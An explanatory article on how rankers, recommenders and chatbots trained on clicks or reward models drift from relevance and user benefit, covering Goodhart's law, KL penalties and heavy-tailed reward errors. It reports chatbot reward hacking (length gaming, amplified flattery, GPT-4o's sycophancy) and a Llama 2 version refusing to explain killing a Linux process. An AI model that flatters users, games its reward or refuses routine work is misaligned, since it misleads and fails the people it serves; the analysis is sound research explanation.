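# Training on Clicks, Purchases and Approval, and the Drift from Relevance and User Benefit

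## Relevance, business metrics and how a model is trained on each

Search engines, recommender systems and chatbots choose what to show people, and the companies that run them train their models in stages. The first stage, pre-training, is broad and uses a lot of text or many examples of which results fit which queries. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower target. In a commercial product, that target is often something the company can count, such as clicks, purchases, approving ratings or continued use. Engagement is any logged action of this kind, and a business metric is a count of such actions that a company tracks.

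Relevance is how well a result matches the meaning of a query or need, whereas user utility is how much the result benefits the person, by that person's own considered judgement. Hardly anyone measures user utility directly. Engineers instead optimise measurable proxies for it, namely relevance grades and engagement logs. Both are therefore open to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once somebody optimises it.

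### Building a ranking model

A ranking model gives each candidate result a score for a given query, and the system sorts the candidates by score. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker for job and people search that starts as an openly available language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. After pre-training on text, the model can represent what a job advert is about, but it predicts the next word rather than scoring candidates.

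Relevance training comes next, and it requires someone to decide what counts as a good match. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes Walmart's scale, which runs from 0 ("embarrassing") to 4 ("excellent"), and estimates that human grading costs $0.10 to $0.50 per pair of query and product. Grading the 240 million pairs wanted for each round of retraining would therefore cost $24 million to $120 million. So companies buy a modest number of human grades and train a language model to imitate the graders. LinkedIn's model for this has 8 billion parameters and applies a written product policy. Its agreement with human precedent is 0.77 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. LinkedIn then trained the small job-search ranker on 8 million pairs of query and job, after which further labels brought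 no gain. A general-purpose model does not grade well without this kind of training. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for App Store search, an off-the-shelf model with 30 billion parameters scored only 0.38 out of 1 on F1 when compared with Apple's human graders. A model a tenth of that size reached 0.80 after training on the graders' own decisions.

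Engineers check the resulting order with a score called NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. A common version turns each grade g into a gain of 2^g − 1, so grades of 0, 1 and 3 give gains of 0, 1 and 7. It then divides each gain by log₂(i + 1), where i is the result's position, so that a good result counts for less further down the page. The sum of these discounted gains is the DCG, and dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, which lies between 0 and 1. NDCG@10 covers only the top ten results.

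Suppose three results have relevance grades of 3, 1 and 0, but users click the one graded 0 most often and the one graded 3 least often, perhaps because the worst match has the catchiest title.

| Position | Divide gain by | Ordered by relevance | Ordered by clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 → 7.00 | 0 → 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1 → 0.63 | 1 → 0.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 → 0.00 | 7 → 3.50 |
| DCG | | 7.63 | 4.13 |

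The click order has an NDCG of 4.13 / 7.63, or 0.54, which is the lowest score possible for these three results. The range of possible scores can therefore be much narrower than 0 to 1, which matters when interpreting a company's reported change of one or two hundredths.

After relevance training, engineers fine-tune the model on logs. At LinkedIn, they train a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict clicks, job applications, dismissals and similar actions. The small production ranker then learns to reproduce the outputs of both this engagement model and a relevance model. Because the ranker has already been trained on relevance, this last step can focus on engagement. Borisyuk and colleagues still keep a small weight on relevance to "prevent drift in relevance performance", which suggests they expect some drift without it.

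Other companies order the stages differently. *Pre-trained Language Model based Ranking in Baidu Search* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Chinese search engine trained a language model on three months of corrected click data, which was plentiful, and then fine-tuned it on about 9.7 million human-graded pairs, so the human grades shaped the model last. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yandex music recommender that uses no text or relevance grades and is pre-trained on users' histories of plays, likes and skips. Such a model has no earlier relevance training to drift away from, so any flaws in it must be there from the start.

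The last step is a live experiment, usually an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports one that ran from 7 April to 8 May 2026, with users split evenly, in which the new ranker raised the click rate by 5.3 per cent relative to the old one. In Apple's worldwide test, the main measure was conversion, the share of App Store search sessions with at least one download, which rose by 0.24 per cent. Whether a company adopts a ranker may therefore depend on a business metric, even if engineers trained the ranker partly on relevance.

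### What a click records

Fine-tuning on clicks usually means minimising a cross-entropy loss, which *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) gives in its standard form:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked on the i-th result shown and 0 if not, pᵢ is the model's predicted click probability, and N is the number of results shown. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the user clicks and 2.30 if not. Averaged over many cases, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency of clicks. How well a model with the lowest possible loss ranks results therefore depends on what makes people click.

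Position is one cause. The simplest account, set out in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

P(click on d at position k) = P(user examines position k) × P(d is relevant)

In an invented example, one job advert has a 0.5 chance of being relevant and sits at the top, where 90 per cent of users look, so it draws clicks 45 per cent of the time. A better advert, with a 0.8 chance of being relevant, sits in fifth place, where 30 per cent look, and draws clicks 24 per cent of the time. A model that fits these clicks without accounting for position will score the worse advert higher, so that advert stays on top and collects the next round of clicks as well. Rokon and colleagues make the same criticism of click-based training at Walmart, where the model ends up reproducing the existing system's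 order.

A second formula allows for misplaced trust by replacing the product with αₖ × P(d is relevant) + βₖ, where βₖ represents the clicks that even an irrelevant result attracts because it is at position k. Early evidence for this effect comes from Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), who tracked the eye movements of students answering ten questions with Google in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. In a follow-up, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. When graders preferred the result now in second place, students clicked only the top link ten times and only the second link seven times, though these are small numbers from a few undergraduates. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*,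 later measured the effect of position on a large scale by altering the order of results on a major search engine. Position still matters in LinkedIn's job search, where letting the model's click predictions depend on it raised their AUROC from 0.670 to 0.710. AUROC is the chance of scoring a random clicked result above a random unclicked one, and guessing would give 0.5.

A result's appearance also affects whether users click on it. *Beyond position bias* (2010) found in experiments on Google search that results with more attractive titles drew more clicks than their relevance would explain. According to the blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), the experiments changed which words were bolded in titles and summaries. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) adds the type of media and the height of the result on the screen as influences on clicks. Users also click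 by accident or because of clickbait. When Zou and colleagues ordered Baidu results by raw clicks, the order agreed with human graders on 1.86 pairs for every pair on which it disagreed. Correcting the clicks with other behaviour, such as how long users stayed on the page, raised that ratio to 3.35.

Clicks still carry some information about relevance. When a student in the first part of the eye-tracking study clicked one result after skipping another above it, graders agreed that the clicked one looked better in 81 per cent of cases, while two graders agreed with each other in 89.5 per cent. Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are poor absolute judgements of a result but decent comparisons between results. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) questions whether "bias" is the right word for users' preference for the top result. It argues that this preference can be a sensible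 inference, since search engines put results at the top because they are probably relevant, and users understand this. If that is right, a correction that removes the whole effect of position also removes some evidence of relevance. The corrections have also had a mixed record. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) reports that click-based and grade-based objectives still diverged on Baidu's public data after researchers applied them.

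### The parallel path for a chatbot

A chatbot begins in the same place, with a model that predicts the next word of a very large body of text. Engineers then fine-tune it on example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. After that they collect preferences. A person sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict such choices by giving each answer a score r. The usual loss for one comparison is

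L = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is small when the preferred answer has the higher score. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with a choice between two answers in place of a click. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, a cost for moving the output probabilities away from those of a reference model, commonly limits how far this goes.

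*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) notes that reward models typically agree with held-out human choices only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. A company can also retrain its reward model on data from its own users rather than on choices made by paid annotators, which can bring business metrics into the chatbot's training.

However, search rankers and chatbots do not go through equivalent training stages. A search ranker trained on relevance already does something close to what the user wants, so engineers can check how much of that ability remains after fine-tuning on clicks. Next-word pre-training teaches a chatbot to produce likely text, which may be wrong, rude or irrelevant. The chatbot has little usefulness at that point, and preference training provides a large part of what it later has. The sensible baseline for detecting drift in a chatbot is therefore the model after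 it has learned from example answers, or at an earlier point in reinforcement learning.

### Where the term "objective mismatch" comes from

The name for this kind of problem, objective mismatch, comes from robotics-style control. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that engineers train the predictor for accuracy but care about how well the agent performs its task, which better accuracy does not necessarily improve. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image predictor with limited capacity, which may reduce its error most by getting the background right while missing the small moving object that the agent has to control.

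Lambert and colleagues also built a counterexample. They took a trained predictor for a standard simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would make the agent fail without making the predictions worse. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98 while the measured accuracy rose slightly. The result shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee good performance, but because the researchers searched for a bad case, it does not show how often such failures happen by accident. By 2023, researchers had proposed enough solutions for Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) to sort them into a taxonomy in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

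Lambert and Calandra applied the phrase "objective mismatch" to chatbots in the same year and argued that the problem is harder there, because open-ended conversation lacks the true reward that a control task has. Engineers tend to assume that progress on the reward model, the chatbot or the tests used to judge the finished product means progress on the other two, although the three are separate. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. They treat next-word prediction as a separate and milder mismatch, since developers read a rising reward as proof that users are better off, but nobody reads a falling next-word loss that way. In its broader sense, which also covers search engines and feeds, objective mismatch is any difference between what engineers train a model to maximise and what they want the whole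 system to achieve.

### From relevance to user utility

Relevance, clicks, purchases and user utility are only loosely linked, though a shop or search engine hopes each will lead to the next. In LinkedIn's people search, a model trained only on relevance was no better than guessing at predicting whom a searcher would follow or message (AUROC 0.49 and 0.51). Fine-tuning on engagement raised those figures to 0.82 and 0.83, and adding information about the searcher and their network raised them further. Much of this improvement is legitimate, because whom a person wants to contact depends on whom they already know, and a grader who sees only a query and a profile cannot take that into account.

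The real estate test tracked scheduled property visits as well as clicks, and both reportedly improved. A scheduled visit is better evidence than a click that someone found a suitable home, but it is still a logged action. So is a purchase, and the log doesn't record whether the buyer regrets it a month later.

Relevance labels are also a proxy for user benefit, and sometimes a narrow one. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared YouTube's ordering of recommended videos with their closeness in meaning to the video the user watched next. YouTube ranked the watched video well, perhaps partly because its placement had encouraged the choice, but it ranked a near-identical alternative no better than chance. Closeness in meaning is only one part of a good recommendation, since a viewer who has just finished a video on sourdough may not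 want another. A fall in measured relevance therefore doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off.

Lost relevance is different from lost user utility. Relevance is lost when results match the query or topic less well. In a recommendation example from *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* (2025), a model that learned only which items users engage with together reached 22.4 per cent semantic relevance, compared with 37.5 per cent for a pre-trained model that used only content. User utility is lost when people are worse off in their own judgment. This can happen even when results are relevant, as when a shop promotes an on-topic but overpriced product, or when a chatbot flatters users, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Detecting this loss takes evidence from outside the click log, such as what users say when asked.

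Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, such as writing coherent text or following instructions. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. To guard against it, Netflix also trains the recommender described in *GenRec* (2026) to predict text while it learns to rank titles by high-value engagement, partly so that staff can still steer it with written prompts. If a model only has to rank films, it could lose much of its general ability without viewers noticing.

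## Why optimising a proxy can lower the goal

Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular. Both versions describe a measure that stops tracking the goal, which is less serious than the goal getting worse. If clicks merely stopped tracking relevance, further training on clicks would waste money without changing relevance. Relevance drops only if the results that draw the most clicks are less relevant than the ones they replace.

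### Four ways the link can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these failures into four kinds. They imagine a decision-maker who cares about a goal G but can act only on a measure M, and who keeps the options whose M exceeds a threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Suppose a search engine ranks new pages by their click rate among the first hundred visitors. The top page is probably both good and lucky, and its click rate will drop as more people see it. If luck and quality vary equally and both follow normal distributions, half of any page's lead over the average is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for luck in advance.

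Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the link between the proxy and the goal was observed. Among ordinary product pages, those that mention the query's words more often may well be more relevant, but the page that mentions them most often may just repeat "running shoes" two hundred times. In this example, a simple rule fits the ordinary range and fails outside it. In other cases, the underlying process changes. For example, a three-minute visit to a page suggests more interest than a ten-second one, but a three-hour visit suggests that the user left the tab open.

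Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Readers who find an article useful tend to scroll further, so scrolling predicts usefulness. If the publisher then moves the key paragraph to the bottom, people scroll more but learn no more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length. Training on that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

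In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own aims. For example, once a marketplace ranks products by clicks, sellers have a reason to write misleading titles. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator.

The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection matters for rankings. If noise is independent of quality, a better item is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any threshold, so the noise can make selection useless but can't make the selected items worse on average than a random pick. They can be worse only if the error is somehow connected to low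 quality.

### How the sign can reverse

A small calculation shows how this connection works. Give each candidate result a relevance R and an attractiveness A, such as the pull of its title, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. Let ρ be the correlation between them. Suppose clicks follow the proxy M = R + wA, where w is the weight of attractiveness. Then

Cov(R, M) = 1 + wρ

Var(M) = 1 + w² + 2wρ

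If R and A are jointly normal, an item that lies z standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected relevance of

E[R] = z × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

If ρ is −0.5, catchier results tend to be less relevant. For an item two standard deviations above average on the proxy, expected relevance with w = 1 is 2 × 0.5 / √1, or 1.0 above average. With w = 3 it is 2 × (−0.5) / √7, or 0.38 below average, so results picked at random would be more relevant on average.

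| Weight on attractiveness (w) | Expected relevance if ρ = 0 | Expected relevance if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −0.38 |

The square root is always positive, so the sign depends only on 1 + wρ. This is negative when the correlation ρ is −0.5 and w exceeds 2, but never when ρ is zero. A more accurate click model does not prevent the problem, because the error lies in what people click on, not in the prediction.

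However, a ranker already trained for relevance doesn't start from random order. If its relevance labels are good, it starts near the top row of the table, and any move down the table lowers relevance, whether or not the sign reverses. Even with uncorrelated traits, equal weights reduce expected relevance from 2.00 to 1.41. Mild drift therefore needs no special conditions, but the ranking becomes worse than random only under quite demanding ones.

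Relevance and attractiveness can be negatively correlated among the items being ranked even if they are unrelated in the catalogue as a whole. Large systems usually rank a shortlist picked by an earlier stage. If that stage keeps the half of the catalogue with the higher R + A, the correlation within the shortlist is about −0.47, because an irrelevant item must be attractive to get in. The figure will differ for real shortlists, but this kind of selection generally pushes the correlation in the same direction.

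Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general version. Let the goal have variance a, the error (here wA) variance b, and the two a covariance c. Among items whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising as m rises, although the correlation between goal and proxy among the top items fades to zero. They call this "benign" Goodhart. The assumption rules out a reversal because a covariance cannot be larger in size than √(ab), which is less than a whenever b is less than a. The example with w = 3 does not meet this assumption, since the error has a variance of 9 and the goal a variance of 1.

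For a normally distributed proxy, whether optimising clicks lowers relevance depends on whether the two are still positively correlated across all candidates. Zou and colleagues compared raw clicks with human grades at Baidu and found that they were. This suggests that optimising clicks would not lower relevance there, but it is little evidence of how much relevance a ranker trained on clicks would lose compared with one trained on grades.

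### What a KL penalty does

Chatbot training has a brake that click training often lacks. The KL penalty described earlier charges the model for moving away from a reference model. Write π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) for the reward and b for the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

E[r(y)] − b × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL term is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers that the new model gives. To solve this, define

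π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the best π is π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof and notes that researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modelling reached the same formula largely independently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update in which the reference model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

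Suppose the reference model flatters the user with probability 0.2 and otherwise answers frankly, and that flattery earns 1 more unit of reward than a frank answer. The starting odds of flattery are 0.25 to 1. At b = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, raising the probability of flattery to 0.65. At b = 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises to 0.93.

Under the comparison loss used for reward models, an advantage of 1 corresponds to people choosing the flattering answer 73 per cent of the time. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference in the data into near-universal behaviour in the chatbot, even with the penalty in force and the optimiser working as intended.

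The penalty protects much better against rare faults. If flattery had started at one answer in a thousand, it would reach only 0.7 per cent at b = 0.5 and 5 per cent at b = 0.25. The penalty limits the distance from the reference model, so it holds back improvements as much as flattery. Real training won't match these figures exactly, because many of the algorithms in use only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

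### Leaving something out of the proxy

A click proxy wrongly includes attractiveness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the opposite fault, a proxy that omits things people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, each has a lowest possible value, and a resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be. A machine then raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

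Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

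| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy improves the goal at first, because the system takes from attributes it has plenty of and adds to those it lacks. After the even split, each further increase in the proxy does the goal more harm than good, but a company that tracked only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

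Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. But their main theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, utility eventually drops below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The theorem applies when moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is usually because of diminishing returns, as the tenth unit of revenue adds less utility than the first, while each loss of diversity matters more as less of it remains.

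The argument depends on the assumption that the attributes compete. They compete to some extent on any results page, because space on the page and the user's time are limited. But clicks can rise without a loss of relevance. Repairing a broken product photograph, for instance, could raise clicks and help the buyer. The theorem also doesn't establish how much optimisation it takes before the goal falls, and that may be far more than a company would do in practice.

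The same model has two possible solutions. If the machine could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, improving a suitable proxy would also improve utility, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change things much between revisions. If the machine might waste resources, improvement isn't guaranteed, and in the worst case the best policy is to switch it off immediately.

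### Rare but enormous errors

Even if the proxy includes everything that matters to the goal, its largest errors can cause problems. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the goal plus an error, which they at first assume is independent of the goal. They then examine what happens when only the top-scoring options are selected and that fraction gets smaller. The result depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A heavy tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. The usual example is a power law, under which doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a constant factor.

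| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure slowly fades |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Goal rises, then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law | Goal rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Goal and measure stay closely linked |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Goal and measure become negatively correlated near the top |

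The fall back to the average comes from error in the scores. If true quality never exceeds 1, a score of 50 is almost all error. Bad items are about as likely as good ones to have an error that large, so selecting for scores of 50 is like selecting at random. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

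El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when the error is heavy-tailed and the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half may be counter-productive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires 0.99995. If the error is normally distributed, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 keeps measure and goal positively linked down to roughly the best item in 50 billion. A recommender that picks ten videos from ten million is selecting the top millionth, so its safety depends much more on the tail of the error than on the correlation across the whole catalogue.

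Optimising a proxy can lower the goal if the proxy's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet the expected goal falls without limit as optimisation increases, because the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options. Clickbait might behave a little like this if most bad articles get little attention and a few spread very widely.

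El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has already shown. The measure correctly represented the user's original taste but underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that did best on the goal scored 56,539 on it, while the candidate that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2 per cent as much. They call this evidence suggestive, not compelling, and they chose the numbers in the simulation. Still, it shows how a system can pass a test on past data and then fail once it starts to change its users.

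Heavier-tailed errors aren't always worse, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. As the measure rises, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has the lighter tail. How the error and the goal are related can therefore matter as much as the size of the extreme errors.

### Can a KL penalty contain such errors?

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the KL penalty, treating the reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference model.

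When rewards have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference model by producing extreme rewards very rarely. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in a million adds the same amount, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003. The resulting chatbot is almost indistinguishable from the reference model, except that about one answer in a million gets an extremely high score. If that score is due to error in the reward, users gain nothing. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same approach requires a KL divergence close to 1 however large t becomes, so the KL penalty still discourages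 it.

A companion theorem shows that loosening the penalty makes utility rise without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked for light tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, and the rewards looked light-tailed in nearly every case. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03, too small a gain for optimisation to favour it.

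Laboratory experiments have nonetheless found that utility falls when training pushes hard on reward models of this sort. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is wrong, and one of their examples shows that a small departure from independence is enough to cause trouble. In it, utility follows a standard normal distribution. Ordinary items, those within one standard deviation of average utility, have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet among items scoring above 6, ordinary ones with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one, and raising the cutoff further still selects mostly ordinary items.

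For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a reward model that scores familiar answers accurately but scores answers in some mediocre style erratically. The theorem about heavy tails proves that harmful low-KL models exist, but it doesn't show whether training would find one.

### Users who do what they later regret

So far, the goal has been a number attached to each item. When the goal is user utility, a theory also has to explain why people click on or keep watching things that don't benefit them. One general reason is that people often choose something as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple example, that even slight confusion of means with ends in a learned reward can lead to severe misalignment.

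Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, focus on impulse. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. They assume the platform is run to benefit its users, with no conflicting profit motive, but can observe only their behaviour.

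In the model, a user consumes items one after another and has two ways of deciding. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides. It keeps its interest after each item with probability q, and while interested it gets value v per item. Every item also costs W, the value of doing something else. The user stays for an average of 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items, followed by p/(1 − p) items consumed on impulse alone. Expected session length T and utility S are therefore

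T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the considered side keeps the user away and both quantities are zero. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | Session length | User utility |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 4/5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More lasting interest: p = 0, q = 5/6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish: p = 1/2, q = 4/5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still: p = 5/7, q = 4/5 | 7.5 | 0 |
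| Any higher p, q = 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same gain, from 5 items to 6, for the change that helps the user and the one that hurts. If the platform then kept increasing moreishness, sessions would lengthen until the user's utility reached zero, and then the user would quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions gives users no net benefit.

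More generally, they prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, the most engaging content must either create a stronger impulse to keep consuming or hold people's interest for longer while offering less value per item. A repair tutorial split into twelve videos is an example of the second case, and it can raise viewing time even if viewers aren't impulsive.

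In their model, making content more moreish can benefit users up to a point if moreishness and value rise together, as they might with a gripping documentary series. No user ends up worse off overall than without the platform, because people in the model correctly predict how a visit will turn out and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. Real people who misjudge their own self-control could do worse than the formulas allow.

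Since p and q can't be inferred from session lengths, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest occasional surveys. If people report less satisfaction after longer sessions, the content is probably moreish, and the platform should rely less on engagement. Surveys yield far less data than logs, so they propose using them to decide whether engagement is a sound target, not as the target itself.

### Users whose enthusiasm a click can't record

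*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who never act on impulse and always choose the option they value most. The platform still serves them poorly, because a click shows that a user chose an item but not how much they liked it.

On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a small fraction of users and −1 to the rest, so that their average value across users is zero. If 1 per cent of users are fans of a niche item, it is worth 99 to each of them. All of these values also include random variation in taste from item to item.

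When fans of niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows those items, because engagement reflects almost none of the benefit of finding a fan. When two popular items are offered, users choose one of them 84 per cent of the time. Discovering a fan could raise that person's engagement to nearly 100 per cent, which adds about 0.15 percentage points to the average across all users. But it would also raise the fan's utility from about 1.9 to about 99 per visit, which adds almost 1 to the average, roughly half of the original utility.

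Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user is a fan, and switches to two popular items once that probability falls below its starting value. Compared with the policy that maximises engagement, and in the limit where fans are very rare, it has these effects:

| Weight on the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
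|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss is small because the test is short. Someone who isn't a fan sees the mixed pair for only about 1.1 visits on average before the policy ends the test, and a popular item is available throughout. As the platform gives more weight to the future, engagement approaches its maximum, and utility approaches the level the platform could achieve if it knew each user's taste from the start.

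The gain of more than 50 per cent with almost no loss of engagement depends on how the model is set up. The rarer the fans, the more enthusiastic they have to be for the average to stay at zero, so a few very enthusiastic people account for the whole improvement while everyone else loses slightly. This counts as a large gain only if it makes sense to add up utility across people in this way. Besbes and colleagues again found large gains in utility with little loss of engagement when few users liked niche items, this time for simulated users with a less extreme spread of tastes and a policy that knew nothing about those tastes in advance.

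This case also complicates the advice on heavy tails. A click is either 0 or 1, which rules out the enormous scores that worry Kwa and colleagues but also means that a click can't reflect an enormous benefit. They make a similar point about a stock-trading program, which would have no reason to account for huge gains and losses if its reward were limited to a fixed range.

### When a proxy is safe

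In theory, training on a proxy is reasonable under some conditions. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement is a good proxy if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and values stay within 0.05 of 1.5, a user whose ideal session lasts five items loses at most 0.58 in utility compared with the best available content. Proxies with light-tailed, independent errors are safe in the models of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and in those of Kwa and colleagues. Omitting an attribute from the proxy does no harm if optimisation does not change that attribute.

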